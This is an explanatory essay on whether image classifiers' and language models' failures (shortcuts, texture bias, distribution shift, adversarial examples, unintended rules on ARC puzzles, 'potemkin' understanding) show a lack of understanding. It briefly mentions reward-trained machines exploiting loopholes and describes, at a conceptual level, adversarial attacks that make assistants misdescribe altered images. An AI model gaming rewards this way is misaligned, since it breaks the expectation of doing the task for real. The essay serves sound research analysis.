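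Across all 326 models, resistance to attacks had no significant correlation with resistance to corruptions or with accuracy on altered pictures. Most of the other qualities tended to improve together, which Hesse and colleagues take as a sign that developers can improve many of them at once. The shared improvement is weak evidence for a single cause, however, because newer models often combine more data, better designs and longer training.

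Reliance on spurious cues also varies with the training data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models trained on images and text. The size of a model's training set and how carefully it was selected predicted resistance to spurious cues more reliably than other design choices did. Making everything bigger did not solve the problem alone.

### Three remedies and four failures

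The grid below combines these results with the earlier ones on stylised pictures, natural shifts and CLIP. "Unknown" means none of these experiments measured the effect.

| Remedy | Adversarial examples | Shortcuts (mainly backgrounds) | Texture bias | Natural distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised training | Unknown, though attacks still work | Unknown | Better | Unknown |
| Adversarial training | Better | Worse with a Euclidean limit, otherwise mixed | Better | Mixed |
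| More varied data | Mixed | Slightly better | Better | Better |

Stylised training has the most gaps. It helps with many corruptions, but Taori and colleagues found that resistance to corruptions was a poor predictor of effective robustness on new photographs, so a large gain on such photographs would be surprising. Adversarial training is rated "mixed" for natural shifts because it helped with paintings and sculptures but hurt with household photographs. More varied data did not always make models harder to attack, and sometimes seems to have made them easier.

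Texture bias is the only failure in the table that every remedy reduces, so it is a poor guide to the others. A new network may prefer shape because it was trained on stylised pictures, on adversarial examples or on a larger collection of photographs, and these remedies affect the other failures differently.

### What a common cause could still mean

If all four failures came from one weakness, and adversarial training removed it, that training should not make any of them worse. The grid is therefore evidence against a single fault that one of these remedies repairs. The failures could still share a cause if each remedy treats only a symptom.

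The best candidate explanation, proposed by Geirhos and colleagues, is that training rewards every pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would want the network to use it. This can even explain why one repair makes another failure worse. Adversarial training makes fragile patterns less useful, so the network has to rely on the patterns that remain, which often include the background. Changing the training data to block "specific shortcuts", as Geirhos and colleagues described, leaves the other shortcuts open.

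Shortcut learning explains why networks so often rely on the wrong features, but it is too general to predict which ones, so researchers still have to find out by experiment. Newton's law of gravitation can be used to calculate both the tides and the paths of the planets. Shortcut learning provides no comparable way to work out a network's texture bias from its worst-case error, or to predict from either one how well the network will recognize objects in an unusual setting, such as a beach.

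It also leaves out part of the vulnerability to attack. Some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network that do not correspond to any useful pattern. According to Ford and colleagues, even a small error rate on noisy pictures is enough to make an attack possible, whatever causes the errors.

A remedy for the shared part would have to show the network which patterns people want it to use. Varied data does some of this, because a cue that works in one collection often fails in another. Cows do not stand on grass in every country's photographs, and hospitals mark their X-rays with different metal tokens. But a faint pattern that appears with deer in every collection would still predict deer however many collections were combined, which may be why more data has helped so much less with adversarial attacks than with unfamiliar photographs.

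## Which failures support the claim that the machine does not understand

A network can label cows by the grass and still have features that pick out the animal, so a mistake alone does not reveal what the network lacks. It is evidence of missing understanding only if a system without understanding is more likely to make it than a system with understanding. Write $E$ for the error, $U$ for "the system understands" and $N$ for "it does not". Bayes' rule then gives

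$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(U\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid U)}\times\frac{P(N)}{P(U)}.$$

If a cattle farmer and someone who has never heard of cows would both miss a cow on a moonless night, the first fraction on the right is about 1, and missing the cow leaves the odds where they were. An error makes that fraction large to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It shows that the system's earlier successes came from something other than the ability people credited it with.
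- It persists when people and the machine work under similar limits.
- It would not occur merely because the boundary between two labels runs close to the picture.
- It does not come from giving too little weight to a feature that the system has learned.

The condition about earlier successes matters most. Those successes were the reason for thinking the machine understood anything, and most errors do not make them less impressive.

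### Knowing something and showing it

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to separate what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does (its performance). Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to neural networks in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" makes an error of performance, because they still know how to conjugate "swim", while an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the competence.

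Experiments can sometimes show whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Even with that obstacle removed, he learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the evidence that the knowledge was missing.

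Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Adapting the task in this way can remove an apparent difference between them. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people recognise an object from a small patch of a picture almost perfectly until the patch shrinks below a critical size, and then fail almost completely. Networks got worse gradually, which seemed to be a fundamental difference, but the patches came from experiments on people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues adapted the experiment so that the patches suited the network, its accuracy dropped sharply too (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, 2021).

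The same reasoning weakens a popular argument from adversarial examples, that networks must process information very differently than people do because they react to changes people can't see. Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. If the screen or the eye removes a change before it reaches the brain, people's failure to react to it isn't evidence about how their minds work.

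One gap remained after Firestone's checks. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the difference, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. Many researchers concluded that networks need feedback connections for such problems, but Funke and colleagues later found that they might not. A fair test can therefore reveal a real gap between people and particular networks, but it can't show that no network will ever close it.

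### Too much credit and too little

In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised his colleagues never to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it adequately. Geirhos and colleagues adapted this rule for machines, with shortcuts as the lower explanation. One way to apply it is to test a program that cannot have the ability in question. If a program without access to a film can answer questions about it, then another program's correct answers to those questions are no evidence that it followed the plot. Niven and Kao ran this kind of test when they trained BERT without the claims and reasons it was supposed to judge.

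Morgan's rule can justify withholding credit for an ability, but not concluding that the ability is absent. The rats found their way by smelling the paint, so their behaviour gave no evidence either way about how well they saw colours.

The opposite mistake is to hold machines to a standard that people fail. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this "anthropofabulation", measuring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human abilities. In some comparisons with chimpanzees, the human participants sat on a familiar carer's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas, and researchers overlooked how much the lap might help. Buckner also distrusts phrases like "real learning" and "genuine intelligence", because a critic can tighten the definition every time a machine meets it.

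*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two forms of this bias. One is overlooking side obstacles that stop a model from showing what it can do. The other is dismissing a model's method as not really competent just because it differs from the one people use. The second is a particular risk with texture bias, because that finding shows only that the model's method differs from ours.

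### Rival accounts of understanding

In 2023 Mitchell and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, reviewed the debate over whether large language models understand. They cited a survey of 480 language researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one percent said it could, and 49 percent disagreed.

Some people in this debate judge understanding by what a system can do. Others think it requires concepts, meaning internal models of how things in the world affect each other. They think a system without concepts can still produce correct answers from statistical associations. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding. On their account, large statistical models suit problems that require a great deal of recorded knowledge, while human understanding works better where knowledge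 is limited and causal mechanisms are strong.

Which failures matter most depends on the account of understanding. For those who judge understanding by ability, natural distribution shift matters most because it lowers accuracy on pictures that people actually take, while adversarial noise hardly matters because most users will never encounter it. For those who think understanding requires concepts, shortcuts matter most because they let a system succeed without the concept. If there are several kinds of understanding, a failure may show only that a system lacks the human kind.

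### How each failure does on the four conditions

| Failure | Does it explain the earlier successes? | Does it persist in a fair comparison? | Could a nearby boundary explain it? | Could the weighting of features explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes, if the score collapses without the cue | Mostly, since missing context affects people much less | No | Often, but apparently not for BERT's arguments |
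| Texture bias | Partly | Yes, but less strongly than first reported | No | Largely |
| Natural distribution shift | Seldom | Yes for the older networks | In some cases | Partly |
| Adversarial example | Only where fragile patterns predict the label | Unknown | Yes | Partly |

Shortcuts are the critics' best evidence. Once Niven and Kao balanced the clue words between right and wrong answers, BERT did no better than guessing, so there was no remaining success that understanding the arguments could explain.

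Buckner replies to a similar charge, that machines trained by rewards exploit loopholes, by pointing out that people do too. Players of the video game *Fallout 4*, for example, can spend twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earns a little experience, and nobody concludes that they have misunderstood the game.

His example also suggests a test. If the game's makers remove the loophole, the players can go back to playing normally without relearning anything. The bird classifier passed this test, since it still recognised nearly all the birds against plain grey, but BERT failed it. The X-ray network was in between, since it still ranked patients fairly well within a single hospital. A shortcut therefore supports the claim that the machine does not understand only when little or nothing of its ability remains without the shortcut.

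Texture bias is weaker evidence. Firestone imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one of whom says "man" and the other "marble". It would be silly to infer from their answers that they see differently. He also points out that networks began to classify by shape when their training pictures required it, so they had been able to learn shape but were using a different strategy.

Critics can make a better argument from BagNets, which classified images from small patches and showed that a network can score well on ImageNet without recognising whole shapes. But this argument concerns only one ability. Skin is also part of an elephant, whereas grass is not part of a cow, so a network that relies on skin has at least learned something about elephants.

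When a system's accuracy drops under natural distribution shift, the system is less reliable than its test score suggested, but we need to know what caused the drop before inferring that it lacks understanding. On ImageNetV2, a slight increase in difficulty explains most of the drop, although people did equally well on both sets. Results on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects at odd angles, support the critics more strongly. Replacing the network's last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the network probably lacked some of the features it needed. A network that recognises chairs only when they are upright has learned what photographs of chairs usually look like, and it is fair to say it has a poor grasp of chairs. This criticism applies much more to the networks of the 2010s than to later ones trained on varied web pictures.

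Adversarial examples meet the conditions least well. Networks with random parameters have them too, so their existence does little to distinguish networks that have learned a concept from networks that haven't. The comparison with people is also uneven, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient exactly but not a brain's. People resist attacks designed for machines, but nobody knows how well they would resist an attacker who had the same access to their brains.

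### Should "turtle" rule out "rifle"?

Critics reasonably reply that knowing what a concept excludes is part of having it. Someone who knows what a turtle is also knows that it is not a rifle, and that no pattern on its shell could turn it into one. A classifier that can switch from "turtle" to "rifle" while the head, shell and flippers are in plain view evidently lacks this knowledge, whatever the geometry of its decision boundaries.

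This is right about the classifier. The usual loss depends only on the score of the correct label, so training penalizes confusing a turtle with a rifle no more than confusing it with another species of turtle. The loss gives the network no information that one label is an animal and the other a weapon. But we can work this out from the training method alone, and it is just as true of a network that resists attacks or has never been attacked, so the printed turtle illustrates the gap vividly but adds little evidence for it.

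A system can also have the relevant knowledge and still give the wrong answer. Today's assistants can explain why a panda is not a dog, yet attackers have made them describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The attack changes the model's internal encoding of the picture, and if that encoding no longer indicates a panda, the model's knowledge of pandas does not help. Similarly, a person who knows all about turtles could mistake one for a rock in murky water.

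The critics would have a much stronger case if a model listed a head, a shell and four flippers and still labeled the object a rifle. It would have perceived the object correctly but misunderstood what the word "rifle" means.

Some adversarial examples exploit patterns that help the network classify ordinary pictures. Those patterns, like shortcuts, explain part of its success. Such examples are evidence that the network works differently from people, but they are evidence that it lacks a concept only if it loses most of its ability without those patterns.

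### Why the safety warning doesn't depend on this

Mitchell's warning about trusting machines too much applies whenever a system fails in ways its users don't expect, even if none of the four conditions is met. Suppose two programs each misread 5 percent of X-rays. One makes its mistakes on blurred images, which doctors check anyway, and the other on sharp images from a hospital with a new scanner. The second program is much more dangerous, even if neither understands anything about lungs.

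Buckner makes the same distinction. He rejects the argument that adversarial examples expose deep learning as a sham, but adds that this does not make them less of a security threat.

Understanding affects safety indirectly. When a system uses the same concepts as people, it tends to make mistakes where people expect them, such as in photos of a cow half hidden behind a gate or at dusk. A system that relies on the metal tokens in a hospital's X-rays will fail where nobody would think to look. A buyer can still measure these failures without settling what the system understands.

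### Right answers from unintended rules

Since 2025 the argument has shifted from strange mistakes towards whether models reach correct answers through the right idea. Much of it concerns ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. The solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent at its highest effort setting, while people averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier set.

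In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) give the full results of the experiment from Mitchell's group. They tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, each about a basic concept such as "inside and outside". They then sorted by hand the rules the models stated into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and wrong rules.

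In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the rarest colour numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

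The models received each puzzle either as a grid of numbers or as a picture. The table gives results for models that could also run computer code.

| Model | Right grid, from numbers (%) | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule (%) | Right grid, from pictures (%) | Intended rule, from pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
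| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

People, who saw pictures, got 73 percent of the grids right. About 7 percent of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, but the researchers could not classify roughly another 19 percent of the rules people gave. If all of those were unintended, the figure for people would be about 26 percent, almost the same as for o3. That is an extreme assumption, and the wording of the rules suggests a real difference, since people wrote more about objects and the models more about cells, rows and numbers.

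The comparison is also not quite fair, because only the models saw numbers and could be misled by patterns in them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the number grids. They reply that others had taken high scores on the same kind of grids as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails. They are right, but as with Morgan's rule, this is a reason to withhold credit and doesn't show that the models lack the concepts.

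With pictures, by contrast, accuracy alone would have made the models look worse at abstraction than they were. All three stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid, partly because they misjudged things like the grid's size. Formatting also hid some ability. When the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format, Claude's score on number grids without code rose from 60.2 to 72.5 percent. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank which found that a task's side demands can mask a model's abilities.

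A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. The models' rules matched the models' own grids more than 90 percent of the time, so they at least describe what the models did. People's explanations have the same weakness. In experiments on "choice blindness", which Buckner describes, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for another, and most people readily explain why they chose the replacement.

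### Consistency, and what models represent inside

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models apply a rule consistently. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2 percent.

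Careless slips could produce much of the gap, even though it looks like a poor grasp of the rules. A solver who knows a rule but gets one grid in ten wrong will get all ten right only 35 percent of the time, since $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. If the model had an independent 63.5 percent chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten about 1 percent of the time. If it had either applied each rule flawlessly or failed on all ten grids, the figure would have been about 63 percent. The actual result is between these two figures, and fits a mixture of slips and partly correct rules.

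Puzzles about same and different, the relation the networks failed on in Firestone's example, were still among the hardest, at 36.3 percent. Puzzles about finding the centre were the easiest, at 83.3 percent.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations. They compared pairs of puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, with pairs that required different ones. In one middle layer, the same-operation pairs were closer together 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 71.6 percent. The model evidently represents something more abstract than the grids' appearance. But the researchers have not shown that it uses this information to find its answers, and the grouping followed operations more closely than the concepts the puzzles were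 about.

Consistency does not prove understanding either. A small network with 18 million parameters, trained on 24 examples of each puzzle's rule, solved all ten grids in 58.3 percent of the puzzles. It outperformed all the large models, but its training had covered only these puzzles.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, which is why teachers ask for definitions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time but did much worse on questions that required using the concepts. The "potemkin rate", the percentage of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly, was high for every model and in every subject.

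This result bears on the condition about earlier successes, because if a model can define a haiku but cannot tell whether a poem is one, its correct definition must have come from something less than a grasp of haiku, perhaps from the many definitions in its training text. The teacher's method works for people because their misunderstandings usually show in their definitions, but a model may misunderstand in ways that no student does.

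But a model can also misuse a concept by making a slip. Language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so a model that correctly states that a haiku's first line needs five syllables may still write six. In one analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues count a concept as understood only if a model also correctly answers ten questions about its use. A model that errs on one question in ten on average would usually fail that test. They also acknowledge that a proper test might need more than one definition question. The finding is good evidence that a correct definition is a poor test of these models, but weaker evidence about whether they understand the concepts.

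### Models that prove theorems and misread pictures

Leading model families now prove major theorems, yet their models still misdescribe pictures that attackers have altered.

Someone who infers from the altered pictures that such models understand nothing now has to explain how they can do mathematics. Critics answer that competence is not understanding. They use "competence" in the everyday sense of skill, whereas Firestone uses it for the knowledge behind the skill. The critics are right that skill is not understanding, because a proof is valid if every step follows, whether its author understood it or found it by blind search.

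Still, Morgan's rule applies only when a simpler explanation is adequate. BERT could exploit clue words because its test items had an accidental regularity. That kind of regularity can't explain a valid proof of a theorem nobody had proved before, because there was no answer key. Such a proof doesn't establish that a model understands mathematics as a mathematician does, but the usual reason for denying that it understands doesn't apply.

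If skill doesn't prove understanding, a lack of skill doesn't disprove it. Adversarial attacks on pictures reveal a weakness in how models encode images, but they are almost irrelevant to whether the models understand mathematics. Leonhard Euler produced much of his mathematics after going nearly blind. Euler knew he could barely see, however, whereas an assistant that describes an altered picture of a panda as a dog may give its user no reason to doubt the description.
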